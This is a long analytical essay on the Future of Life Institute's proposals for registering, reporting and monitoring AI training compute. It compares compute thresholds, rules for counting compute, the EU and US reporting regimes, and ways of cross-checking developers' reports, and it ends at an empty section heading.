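# The Future of Life Institute's Campaign for Mandatory Reporting and Monitoring of AI Training Compute

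## What the institute asked for in 2023, and the argument for watching compute

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is an independent nonprofit that works on the risks and benefits of powerful technologies, especially artificial intelligence. Its president and co-founder, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, says in a statement on US Senator Chuck Schumer's website that it has worked with governments, industry and academia since 2014. In 2017 the institute coordinated the Asilomar AI Principles, an early set of guidelines for the field. Hendrix (2023) noted in *AI Researchers, Executives Call for Pause on Training New Systems* that Elon Musk was among its funders and advisers. Since spring 2023, FLI has pressed governments to find out who is training very large AI models and how much computing power they use, and to verify that information.

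An AI model is a very large array of numbers called parameters, and training adjusts those numbers to fit data. A single arithmetic step in this process is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Training compute is the total number of operations used to produce a model, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures the speed of a chip or a cluster of chips. *Training Compute Thresholds*, by Heim and Koessler (2024), two researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, gives the example of NVIDIA's A100 chip, which runs at 312 trillion FLOP/s and so performs about 1.9 x 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that speed, 10,000 such chips would need about a year to reach 10^26 FLOP, the figure at the center of much of the American debate.

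A government can regulate training runs in several ways, some much stricter than others. Registration records the run, the model or the chips with a public authority. Reporting requires a developer to give the authority specified information, once or at set intervals. Monitoring means that the authority observes computing use itself or checks reports against other evidence. Pre-approval, also called licensing, forbids training until the authority agrees. A compute cap forbids training or running a model above a certain amount of compute, regardless of the developer's assurances. Most of these rules need a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which they apply.

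### The open letter and the brief that followed it

On 22 March 2023 FLI published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, including the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio. By September more than 30,000 had signed, according to FLI's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023). FLI acknowledged in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the early list contained some false names and that not all signatories fully agreed with the letter.

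On 12 April, three weeks after the letter called on laboratories to stop some of their work, FLI published *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), a fourteen-page brief on what governments should do whether or not the laboratories complied. The brief, which FLI revised on 19 April, made seven recommendations: mandatory third-party auditing and certification for certain AI systems, regulation of access to computing power, national AI agencies, liability for harm that AI causes, measures to prevent and trace leaks of models, more public money for technical safety research, and standards for identifying and managing AI-generated content and recommendations.

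Under the recommendation on computing power, a developer would have to complete a comprehensive risk assessment before getting access to large amounts of specialised AI compute. The assessment would include a detailed plan for minimising risks to individuals, communities and society, consider risks further down the value chain, and ensure that AI labs check who their customers are. Governments would monitor compute use at data centres in their territory. Chip firmware, the low-level software inside the hardware, would alert regulators to unauthorised large training runs. High-volume suppliers of high-performance computing components, and cloud companies that rent out large amounts of compute, would have to run know-your-customer checks, verifying who a buyer is and what the purchase is for.

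The know-your-customer rule was meant to close a gap in US export controls. In October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring licences to export many of these components, but only to certain destinations, so officials could not use the licences to track equipment accumulating inside the United States. Chinese companies had also got round the controls by renting compute from cloud providers.

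Most of this is monitoring, with a step close to pre-approval at the start. It is unclear how close, because the brief makes access conditional on completing an assessment but does not require an authority to agree with the result. Yet the firmware is supposed to flag "unauthorized" runs, which implies that someone authorises the others. The brief does not propose a register of training runs or a cap.

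It also gives no FLOP figure for "large amounts" of compute and leaves the definition to the national agencies proposed in its third recommendation. For these agencies, FLI adopted a blueprint that the economist Anton Korinek had published at the Brookings Institution in 2021. Korinek's agency would follow progress in AI and set its own threshold for oversight, for instance by compute or by the number of people a system affects. It would also define reporting requirements for advanced AI companies, audit effects on the public, and have enforcement powers. FLI put numbers on its proposals only in later papers.

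FLI cited other people's work on its compute proposals rather than presenting them as its own invention. For a detailed scheme of government compute monitoring, its notes refer readers to a 2022 submission by Jess Whittlestone and colleagues. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, drafted that submission with several staff members of the AI company Anthropic. For technical limits on how and when developers train AI systems, FLI cites Yonadav Shavit of Harvard.

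Public reaction was mostly about the pause, and little of it addressed the compute proposals. Some of the best-known criticism came too early to address them. *Time* published an essay on 29 March titled "The Open Letter on AI Doesn't Go Far Enough", and in early April Reuters reported Bill Gates's view that a pause would not "solve challenges". The laboratories carried on, and at the end of May FLI saw "no hint of a pause, or even a slowdown" (*FLI on a Statement on AI Risk and Next Steps*, 2023). Tegmark's statement on Schumer's website shows that the institute had access to legislators, but not that any of them took up the second recommendation. In 2024, Heim and Koessler counted only a few papers that discuss compute as a point of control for AI and suggest training-compute thresholds. They cited four, and FLI's brief was not among them. That is unsurprising for a short advocacy document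 built on other people's research, but it makes the brief's separate influence hard to trace.

### The argument from compute

The case for the second recommendation takes up only a few sentences of the Future of Life Institute's brief, and it rests on three premises:

1. The compute used to train a general-purpose system largely correlates with the system's capabilities and with the size of its risks.
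2. Compute is easier to measure, monitor and govern than talent, data or algorithms.
3. The supply chain for advanced AI chips is highly centralised.

If these hold, a government can find the riskiest projects by monitoring compute, and FLI concluded that governments should do so. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a much longer treatment, relies on similar properties: outsiders can detect compute, suppliers can deny it to a buyer, anyone with the records can count it, and its supply chain is concentrated.

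### Does compute track capability?

Scaling laws support the first premise. When developers train models with more compute, the models' prediction error falls in a regular way, and lower error tends to go with greater capability. Heim and Koessler add that a more capable model will probably have more users who rely on it more heavily, so its failures would do more harm. FLI's own evidence was a chart showing that GPT-4 was trained with about eight times the compute of the next model.

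Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab Cohere For AI, argued in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the thresholds governments had written were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", because the relation between compute and risk is uncertain and changes fast. She gives examples of small models that beat bigger ones, such as Aya 23 8B, which easily outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of the parameters. She credits better data and training methods for much of the recent progress. She also points out that some harms, such as toxic text and the leaking of memorised private data, already appear in models far below any legal threshold, and that no government had justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over some other number.

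The comparison of model sizes is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model with few parameters trained on a lot of data can use more compute than a model with many parameters trained on little. The general point about efficiency is much stronger, and there are now figures to support it.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls. They put 179 models on one capability scale, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. They assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F as C = k log F + b, where k is how much capability rises with log compute and b is the quality of the algorithms. To find k, they compared models within three of Meta's LLaMA families, whose members share a training recipe, and got an average of 0.168. Among models at the frontier, b rose by 0.297 a year.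 The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

At that rate, training a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^26 / 6^3, or about 4.6 x 10^23, FLOP in three years. The compute needed would fall from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP in about fifteen months.

The sixfold figure is uncertain. The three LLaMA families give separate estimates of about 5, 4 and 20, and the full range is 1 (no gain) to 50. Ho and colleagues distrust the family with the highest estimate but had no strong reason to drop it. When they included only the most efficient models of each period, the central estimate rose to 9. They also assumed that efficiency improves equally fast at small and large scales, but lacked the data to test this.

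*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit, estimates algorithmic progress at 16× to 60× a year for 2023–2025. A commenter on the piece on the forum LessWrong objected that the estimate starts from models such as Grok 3, whose makers had used extra compute to make up for poor algorithms, so later models look efficient by comparison. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives a much lower figure, about 30% a year since 2018, for gains in the core learning algorithm. That figure excludes the Transformer architecture itself, and the piece counts other kinds of improvement separately.

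| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | 10^26 FLOP after three years |
|---|---|---|
| *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, core algorithms only | 1.3× | 4.6 x 10^25 |
| Ho and colleagues, central | 6× | 4.6 x 10^23 |
| Ho and colleagues, most efficient models | 9× | 1.4 x 10^23 |
| Ho and colleagues, top of range | 50× | 8 x 10^20 |
| MIRI | 16–60× | 2.4 x 10^22 to 4.6 x 10^20 |

The smallest numbers in the last column are hard to take seriously as forecasts. Four A100 chips could perform 8 x 10^20 FLOP in roughly a week. But even under the central estimate, a model that only a rich company could train at first would need less than 1/200 of the compute three years later.

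In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded to a similar release by OpenAI by publishing the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well its models predict text, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). The release mattered for compute thresholds because it disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had each taken less than 10^26 FLOP, in many cases much less. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026) reported this in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, drawing on a post by Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish. In the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) quoted it from Kaplan's release and added that the count includes the later stages of training.

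backslashN thought this looked like very bad news for any agreement that depends on verifying compute. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more than 10^26 FLOPs. Nesov guessed that Fable 5.0 took 3 x 10^26, and that a copy of it would still need about 10^26 even with the newest methods. If so, a threshold of 10^26 would cover only the strongest models and miss many just below them. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026) reports that McCandlish drew a similar conclusion, that a threshold of 10^26 alone can miss capable models. According to the article, Anthropic has proposed 10^25 instead since June 2026, though it expects the change to cover more of its own models than most rivals' models.

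More efficient training is one of several ways a capable model can stay below the threshold. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) concerns compute used when a model is running. A model below the threshold may perform like one above it if its operator lets it work longer on each question, at least until the extra work stops helping. Developers can also train a small model on a larger one's outputs (distillation) or fine-tune an existing model, typically with less than 1% of the original compute, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models, so their sixfold figure does not cover distillation.

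The premise still holds in a weaker form. With the methods available at any given time, more compute produces more capability, but a fixed number of FLOP soon stops corresponding to the same level of danger. FLI partly anticipated this. It conceded in the brief that better chips and algorithms would reduce the resources required, but argued that the *most powerful* systems would probably stay too expensive for all but the best-resourced players. That may well be true, and it supports a rule aimed at the leading developers, but it doesn't address followers who reach last year's frontier cheaply.

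Proposals differ on how a compute threshold should change over time. Hooker recommended a threshold that adjusts automatically to a percentile of each year's models, combined with other measures of risk. That would continue to cover the leading models, but a model with a known dangerous ability would fall below the threshold as the field advanced. Keeping such a model covered means lowering the threshold every year, and Heim and Koessler warn that the duty would then reach a growing number of increasingly small developers. They also see grounds for raising a threshold if the models above it turn out to be harmless. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which favours thresholds, leaves the direction to regulators and recommends that they have the power to revise thresholds quickly.

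### Measurement and supply

The second premise holds up better, though it depends on who measures the compute. A developer can estimate a run's compute before training starts, but can't do the same for test results or user numbers, and a cloud provider can confirm the total without seeing trade secrets. These are the main reasons Heim and Koessler prefer compute to other metrics. Everyone else has to guess. FLI's chart of GPT-4 used an outside estimate because OpenAI had released no figure. Nesov had put the Claude Opus 4 models at 3 x 10^26 FLOP and lowered the estimate after Anthropic's disclosure. Errors of that size are a fair argument for compulsory reporting.

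There is no standard way of counting training compute, either. Hooker expects developers to exploit the loopholes this leaves. Heim and Koessler did not think the exact method was critical, because the compute used in the largest runs was growing about fourfold a year and small differences in counting would soon matter little. That was reasonable while new models exceeded every threshold by a wide margin. It is less reasonable if frontier models are trained with close to 10^26 operations or fewer, because the choice of what to count can then decide whether a duty applies.

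Monitoring data centres is also vulnerable to decentralised training, which spreads one run over scattered sites. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* gives this as one reason to expect compute thresholds to fail, though it allows that they were a "plausible first draft" for getting four big companies to talk to the US government. Some newer proposals are not based on individual training runs. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies disclose how they divide all their compute between research, customers and safety work, and that an independent auditor check the figures.

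FLI offered little support for its third premise, that the supply chain is concentrated, and its own example also shows a limit of controlling chip sales. Export licences were possible because so few firms supply the chips, but Chinese companies could still rent chips they could not buy. Controlling who owns chips is therefore less effective than it looks without knowing who uses them, so the checks on cloud customers matter more to the plan than their place at the end of the recommendation suggests.

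### What a threshold may decide

Heim and Koessler accept much of Hooker's evidence but argue that her essay misjudges what thresholds are for. They write that compute is a crude proxy for capability and a cruder one for risk, so it should serve as an initial filter. Crossing the threshold would trigger notification, testing and risk assessment, and the results would determine what the developer must do. A filter can tolerate false alarms, and some misses if other rules catch them, though the efficiency figures suggest misses will become more common. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) makes the same distinction more sharply, arguing that compute thresholds should not set the conditions for allowing a risky activity.

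FLI's plan for monitoring and customer checks stays within that limit. Its condition on access to compute does so only on the milder reading, in which a large run triggers an assessment and the developer may proceed once it is complete. If a regulator could refuse access, it would have to base that decision on the assessment's findings, and the brief does not specify which findings would justify refusal.

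## Which training runs would be covered, and how their compute is counted

The April 2023 brief left national agencies to decide how much compute counts as a large amount. FLI gave figures in its *AI Governance Scorecard and Safety Standards Policy* (2023), published on 30 October, two days before a British government summit on AI. The policy sorts AI systems into four levels and sets conditions for training and deployment at each. A system falls into a level if it crosses the compute threshold or has the capabilities listed for that level.

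Developers of systems at the lowest level, such as a program that only plays chess, have no duties. At the second level, a developer must register its training plans with a national authority, including the data, the model and the compute, and report later incidents. The trigger for this duty is an early sign of dangerous capability, such as bioweapon instructions that are still too unreliable to be useful, rather than an amount of compute. This is awkward because developers must register before training, when a model's abilities are still hard to predict. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which drafts a treaty, bases its limits on compute for this reason. Under FLI's policy, a developer could plan a run of 9 x 10^25 FLOP, expect a harmless model and not register. Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models took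 less than 10^26 FLOP shows that this gap is bigger than it looked at the time.

Compute thresholds apply from the third level up. At 10^26 FLOP, a national authority would have to approve the developer's safety plan before training starts. At 10^27 FLOP, an international agency would have to approve it, or the UN Security Council until such an agency exists. Deploying a model of that size would also require a formal proof that it meets its specifications, including alignment with human values, though nobody knew how to produce such a proof in 2023.

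Even so, the policy has no compute cap. FLI would have allowed a run above 10^27 FLOP if the agency approved it. The accompanying scorecard rates 17 proposals on 12 criteria, and FLI's own policy misses only one, "compute limits". Four of the other proposals have such limits, including those of the campaign group PauseAI and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky.

### From approval to a cap

*Keep the Future Human* (2025), by FLI's executive director, Anthony Aguirre, is stricter about the largest training runs. FLI holds the copyright, but Aguirre writes in the first person, so the figures are best read as his own proposals rather than institute policy.

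| Trigger | FLI's policy (2023) | Aguirre's essay (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Capability alone | Registration at the second level, pre-approval at the third and fourth | Registration if a system is strong in two of autonomy, generality and intelligence, pre-approval if strong in all three |
| Training above 10^25 FLOP | No duty from compute alone | Registration in a US database |
| Training above 10^26 FLOP | Pre-approval by a national authority | No further duty from compute alone |
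| Training above 10^27 FLOP | Pre-approval by an international agency | Prohibited |
| Running above 10^20 FLOP/s | No rule | Prohibited |

A training run above 10^27 FLOP thus went from needing approval to being forbidden, and registration gained a compute threshold that developers can check in advance. Between 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP, however, Aguirre's scheme is looser. A run of 3 x 10^26 FLOP needs pre-approval under FLI's policy whatever the model can do, but under Aguirre's scheme it needs only registration, unless the system turns out to be highly autonomous, general and intelligent at once.

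Aguirre already wanted a cap in November 2023, less than three weeks after FLI published a policy without one, so the table should not be read as FLI hardening its position over two years. *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (Aguirre, 2023) left the training limit open as "N" and set the registration threshold at one hundredth of N, a ratio the 2025 figures keep. Aguirre argued in that essay for stopping at about the level of GPT-4, which he put at roughly 10^25 FLOP. The 2025 cap is a hundred times higher. Aguirre notes that it exceeded the compute used to train any system up to that point, and that a larger or smaller number might turn out to be justified.

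Both schemes let an international agency lower the figures as algorithms improve, and Aguirre's also lets the agency raise the cap if it judges that safe. The agency would have to lower them quickly. Aguirre concedes that a limit would not stay useful for long if the compute needed for a given result fell 2.5-fold a year, as it has in image recognition. If it fell sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated for language models, the cap would have to drop from 10^27 to about 1.7 x 10^26 FLOP after one year to block the same capabilities.

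### The compute causal graph

None of these lines means much until someone settles which operations go into the total. Aguirre's 2023 essay had only a footnote on this: the count should include computation spent on preparing data and on any existing neural networks used as ingredients. The 2025 essay's *Appendixes* turn the footnote into a procedure:

1. Take one output of a model, such as an answer to a question. Count every digital computation whose result, had it been different, could have changed that output. In doubtful cases the computation counts.
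2. This brings in the computation that ran the model, trained and fine-tuned it, and prepared its data.
3. If another AI model produced any of that material, repeat the procedure for that model, and for any model behind it.
4. Stop going back at the point where a person made a significant change to the input.

Aguirre calls the resulting set of computations the "compute causal graph". Training compute is all the computation that went into the model. Output compute is training compute plus the computation used to produce a particular answer, and the 10^27 FLOP cap applies to this total. The 10^20 FLOP/s limit applies to how fast output compute grows from one output to the next, which for a single model is roughly the speed of the cluster running it.

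For a model trained only on human-made data, the rule gives the figure that developers usually report. A fine-tuned model's total includes all the compute counted for the original model, plus the compute used for fine-tuning and for preparing the fine-tuning data. A distilled model's total includes the compute used to train the larger model as well as its own. If a developer trains several models and discards some "on the basis of human judgment", the rule doesn't count the compute used to train the discarded ones.

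Suppose a developer trains a small model with 5 x 10^24 FLOP. A larger model generated its training data at a cost of 6 x 10^24, and training the larger model took 9 x 10^25. The developer also made a trial run of 2 x 10^25, looked at the results and threw the model away. Counted by its own run, the small model is well under the 10^25 line. Aguirre's rule gives

5 x 10^24 + 6 x 10^24 + 9 x 10^25 = 1.01 x 10^26 FLOP,

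and the trial adds nothing. The developer would have to register the model.

Because the graph is a set, a computation counts once however many paths lead back to it. But a model's inherited total never shrinks. If a company trained each new model on data from the last, and each step took 10^26 FLOP of new computation, the tenth model would reach the cap. Aguirre may intend this as a barrier against runaway improvement, but it would also stop a company whose individual runs were all modest.

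The rule is hard to apply to ordinary web text, because AI models wrote some of it. Under a literal reading, the graph includes every model whose writing ended up in the training data and could have affected the result, and no developer could add up all that compute. The appendix has no exemption for public data, so a regulator would have to create one.

### Counting what a project spends

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, start from the developer's spending instead of the model's ancestry. Tim Schreier works at FLI, FLI fellowships fund the other two, and they thank Aguirre for comments. Their paper takes no position on thresholds or particular laws. It has seven principles:

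1. Count all the compute and technical costs a project spends, including teacher models and discarded branches.
2. Leave out openly available resources that the developer got free from others.
3. Leave out work done only to reduce risks to society.
4. Allow reasonable estimates where exact figures are unavailable.
5. Require an itemised report that an auditor can check.
6. Set separate thresholds for cost and for compute.
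7. Update the thresholds and the standards regularly.

Casper and colleagues agree with Aguirre that a distilled model's compute count should include the compute used to train its teacher. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose developer reported direct costs of under $6 million. That figure excluded the cost of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model from which V3 had learned. They conclude that the true cost was much greater, but DeepSeek had not published R1's cost, so how much greater is a guess. The draft treaty puts V3's training at 3 x 10^24 FLOP, which is below every threshold in the table above, yet still places the model near the state of the art in August 2025.

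Both texts also reject the narrower method of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI companies. But the Forum would leave out discarded branches, and Aguirre's rule is closer to that than to Casper and colleagues' approach, at least when a person discards them.

In the example, if the developer trained the larger model itself, Casper and colleagues would also count the discarded trial, for a total of 1.21 x 10^26 FLOP. If the larger model was a free one from an unrelated company, they would not count its training, and the total would be 3.1 x 10^25. Aguirre's total is 1.01 x 10^26 in both cases. His rule suits estimates of how capable the small model might be, since it learns as much from another company's free model as from one its developer trained. The rule from Casper and colleagues suits what a developer can know and document.

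Their exemption for open resources would let a developer release a half-finished model and then build on it as an exempt resource. To prevent this, they suggest counting anything the same developer released in, say, the six months before the new project began, and treating companies that formally collaborate as one developer. A developer could still avoid the first rule by waiting longer. The separate cost threshold closes a different loophole. Machine-generated data is cheap but takes a lot of compute, while human-written data is expensive and takes none, so a developer could stay under a single threshold by switching from one to the other.

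### Two ways to estimate the total

*Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) is an external study that Heim co-wrote for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. It describes two methods for calculating the compute that a rule includes.

The hardware-based estimate is C = N x H x L x U, where N is the number of chips, H the peak speed of one chip in FLOP/s, L the duration in seconds and U the share of peak speed achieved, typically 20% to 60% for language models. In the Commission's example, an image model took 200,000 chip-hours on A100s. If each chip has a peak speed of 3 x 10^14 FLOP/s and achieves half of it, the total is about 10^23 FLOP.

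The parameter-based estimate of training compute is C = 6 x N x D, where N is the number of parameters active at each step and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. Passing a token forward through the model takes about two operations per parameter, and the backward pass that adjusts the parameters takes about four. A model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens therefore took about 7.5 x 10^22 FLOP. The formula leaves out some of the work that grows with the length of a text, but for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B a more detailed calculation gave a figure only about 6% higher.

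The hardware estimate is the one a cloud provider could help check. It counts everything that ran on the chips, so it cannot easily separate one activity from another. The parameter formula can separate them, but checking it requires the model's architecture and dataset size, which companies guard closely.

For 23 models with enough published information, the two estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Erben and colleagues want developers to report both, so that a large discrepancy prompts questions. They would compare the average of the two with the threshold, but they specify the geometric mean in their main text and the harmonic mean in their annex. The choice usually makes little difference, but for estimates of 7.3 x 10^24 and 1.46 x 10^25 FLOP, the geometric mean is 1.03 x 10^25, above the EU's threshold of 10^25, and the harmonic mean is 9.7 x 10^24, below it.

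### What the European Commission counts

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, published on 18 July 2025, are the only rules discussed here that an authority has adopted for applying a law. They allow either method of estimation and an error of 30%. As a general rule, a provider should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, and the guidelines list what to include and leave out.

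Compute used to generate synthetic data counts if the developer keeps the data private. Rejected samples are included, so a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count the compute for all 100. Generating publicly accessible synthetic data does not count, because developers may be unable to tell it from other public data. Erben and colleagues had recommended leaving out all reusable synthetic data, though they acknowledged that a recital of the AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities to include.

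When a model is distilled from a larger one, the compute used to train the larger model does not count. Compute used for evaluations, red-teaming (in which testers try to make a model misbehave), and experiments that contribute only what people learn from them is also excluded.

The rules give very different totals for the same small model:

| Rule | Circumstances | Total in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Aguirre | No significant human change to the data | 1.01 x 10^26 |
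| Casper and colleagues | Larger model is the developer's own | 1.21 x 10^26 |
| Casper and colleagues | Larger model is free, from another developer | 3.1 x 10^25 |
| Erben and colleagues | Generated data is reusable text | 5 x 10^24 |
| European Commission | Generated data stays private | 1.1 x 10^25 |
| European Commission | Generated data is public | 5 x 10^24 |

The Commission's total is just above the EU's threshold, and the developer could bring it below by publishing the dataset. The developer might not need to do so, because an honest estimate of 9 x 10^24 FLOP would be below the threshold and still within the permitted error of the true figure.

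The Commission counts the compute used to train any existing weights (a model's learned parameters) that a developer builds into a new model, but a developer that trains on another model's outputs does not have to count that model's compute. Under a separate rule, described in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider with its own duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model that took 9 x 10^25 FLOP to train, that means more than 3 x 10^25. Under Aguirre's rule, any fine-tuned version of that model is above the registration line, however little compute the fine-tuning uses.

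### Gaming, auditing and safety work

The exemption for distillation looks like the most valuable loophole in the Commission's rules. A company could train a very large model, keep it in-house, and sell small models that learned from it, counting only the compute used to train the small models and generate their data. Aguirre's rule closes this loophole, but its count depends heavily on human involvement. If human editors made a "significant" change to the generated data, the compute behind that data would no longer count, and the total in the example would fall from 1.01 x 10^26 to 5 x 10^24 FLOP. The appendix does not define "significant". It also exempts trials that a person discards, which suggests that trials discarded by software may count. A developer could get this exemption by having an employee approve the software's choices, and an auditor would struggle to show that the approval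 was a formality.

Casper and colleagues leave less room for this because they count discarded runs regardless of who discards them. Their rule also fits best with hardware records, which show what a cluster did but not why. Every exemption makes those records harder to use, so Erben and colleagues advise against excluding particular techniques. The Commission, for example, excludes recomputation, in which chips repeat operations to save memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes how chips might perform 1.5 x 10^25 operations for a run declared at 10^25. An auditor would have to decide whether the extra 5 x 10^24 was recomputation or an undeclared run. This difficulty is largely theoretical for now, because regulators rely on developers' own figures and, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, none has an independent technical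 means of checking them.

Aguirre's full graph would be the hardest to audit, because it needs records from every company whose models contributed. The itemised report that Casper and colleagues propose is more practical, because developers would have to justify each exemption in writing and an auditor could at least challenge their reasons.

The same paper would exempt the most safety work, including fine-tuning that teaches a model to refuse criminal requests. Erben and colleagues advise against such exemptions because safety training is hard to separate from training that makes a model more capable. They estimate that all supervised fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 405B took about 1% of the compute of its main training. This supports their view, because counting safety training would rarely push a model over a threshold, while exempting it gives developers a reason to label other training as safety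 work. The Commission's approach is about right. It counts any training that changes the model's parameters but exempts evaluations and red-teaming, since a test that leaves the model unchanged adds nothing to its capabilities.

Discarded runs are the harder case. If the developer in the example threw away its 2 x 10^25 FLOP trial because the model proved dangerous, and then started again, Casper and colleagues would add the abandoned run to the new model's total. Their safety exemption would probably not cover it, because the run was meant to produce a capable model. Aguirre's rule would not add the abandoned run to the total.

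## Reporting to the US government, and how reports would be checked

On 30 October 2023, the day FLI published its policy with thresholds at 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI. The order also used 10^26 as a threshold, but it only required companies to tell the government about training runs above it, while FLI wanted a national authority to approve such runs in advance. The shared number is not evidence that either side took it from the other.

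### The order and the proposed rule

Section 4.2 of the order, printed in the Federal Register (2023), directed the Secretary of Commerce to require two kinds of report. Companies developing "dual-use foundation models", meaning broadly capable models that could seriously threaten security, had to report their training plans, their protection of the model's weights and their red-teaming results. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and computing power.

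Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the duties applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the data was mainly biological sequences. A cluster counted if it was in a single data centre, had networking above 100 gigabits per second and could in theory reach 10^20 operations per second, which would take about 320,000 A100 chips. The order also required Commerce to propose rules that would make US cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models. In April, FLI had asked for checks on all large customers, not only foreign ones.

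Commerce gave the job to its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs export controls. BIS sent developers a mandatory survey in January 2024 and proposed a standing rule in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September. It would have worked like this:

1. Each quarter, a company emails BIS if it is carrying out a training run above 10^26 operations or acquiring a cluster above 10^20 operations per second, or plans to do either within six months.
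2. BIS sends questions about training, security, ownership of the weights, red-teaming and other safety matters. The company has 30 days to answer.
3. The company has 14 days to complete an incomplete answer, and seven to respond to follow-up questions.
4. A company with nothing further to report confirms this for seven quarters in a row and can then stop.

BIS raised the networking speed threshold to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the single data centre requirement, so a cluster spread over neighbouring buildings could count. It counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations and included fine-tuning in its definition of training. It did not say whether a teacher model's compute counts towards the total for a model distilled from it. The compute threshold applied to single training runs, so the developer in the earlier worked example, whose largest run took 9 x 10^25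 FLOP, would have had no run to report.

BIS based its proposal on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president collect information about industries that matter to national defence. Much of BIS's justification is therefore about whether the armed forces and their suppliers can get good, reliable models. The Act also allows officials to inspect premises and records, but BIS proposed no inspections, so it would have depended on what companies reported.

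### What FLI wanted BIS to add

FLI's *Turning Vision into Action* (2024), published in June, called on Congress to require independent audits and a licence before a company could distribute a model above any one of several thresholds: 10^25 FLOP, 100 billion parameters, 2 trillion tokens of training data, or a set score on a test. FLI's *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (2024), sent to BIS on 11 October, asked for much less. It accepted the order's 10^26 threshold and tried to make the reports more informative and harder to fake.

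FLI wanted a company's first report to cover everything relevant up to that date, including its safety and security measures, and each later report to cover changes to those measures. Companies would also have to disclose unforeseen dual-use capabilities within a week of discovering them. The weak point is FLI's definition of "unforeseen" capabilities as those one would not reasonably expect from the planned activities. Under this definition, a developer that expected its model to have every dual-use capability would never have to make a one-week disclosure. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a similar duty with a clearer trigger. MIRI's *Request for Comments on the Proposed Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (2024) gives as its main example a company that decides mid-quarter to train a model above the threshold and has about a week to report the change.

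FLI asked for all the raw data from red-teaming, including odd results that testers usually discard, and for anonymised profiles of the testers showing their expertise and any financial ties to the developer. It argued that averages hide the dangerous cases. If a model gives 100 biologists an average of 10% more help toward a weapon than other methods would, ten of them may have got 20% more and another ten no extra help. This is a good argument for reporting the whole distribution of results, but a weaker one for handing over the raw text, which could include the most dangerous answers the model gave. FLI would accept the range and distribution where a company cannot share the raw data, and that would have been the better default.

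FLI also asked for a confidential channel for employees to report directly to BIS. This was its only proposal that could expose misleading accounts of test results, since counting chips cannot reveal them.

### Checking one report against another

The fourth recommendation was a registry of large clusters in the United States, down to the individual chips. Developers would report which hardware they used for each covered activity. Chip-makers would report large purchases and the buyers, and data centres would report the type, number and total computing power of their chips. Cloud companies would verify the identity and purposes of large domestic customers. AI companies that resold many chips would also have to report those sales, because FLI expected them to sell off their current chips when NVIDIA's next generation arrived.

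Suppose a chip-maker reports selling 40,000 A100s to a company, but the company's data centre report lists 30,000 and its training report lists 20,000. BIS would know to ask about the 10,000 chips that never reached a declared building and the 10,000 that were in the data centre but not used for the reported training. BIS could also calculate that 30,000 A100s running at full speed for 90 days perform about 7.3 x 10^25 operations, so the company could not have completed a run of 10^26 operations in that building in one quarter.

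Below the ceiling, the records show very little about what the chips did, such as whether they trained a model or answered customers' questions. FLI thought data centres could spot training from spikes in use, but a company that trains all the time produces no spike. MIRI wanted operators to report how much of each cluster's work was training, along with the cluster's power use, which an outsider can at least measure.

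The scheme also works best when the reports come from different companies. If a laboratory rents NVIDIA chips from a cloud provider, its report could be checked against independent records from NVIDIA and the provider. But Google designs its own AI chips, runs its own data centres and trains its own models, so all three reports would come from Google.

### Where to draw the line for clusters

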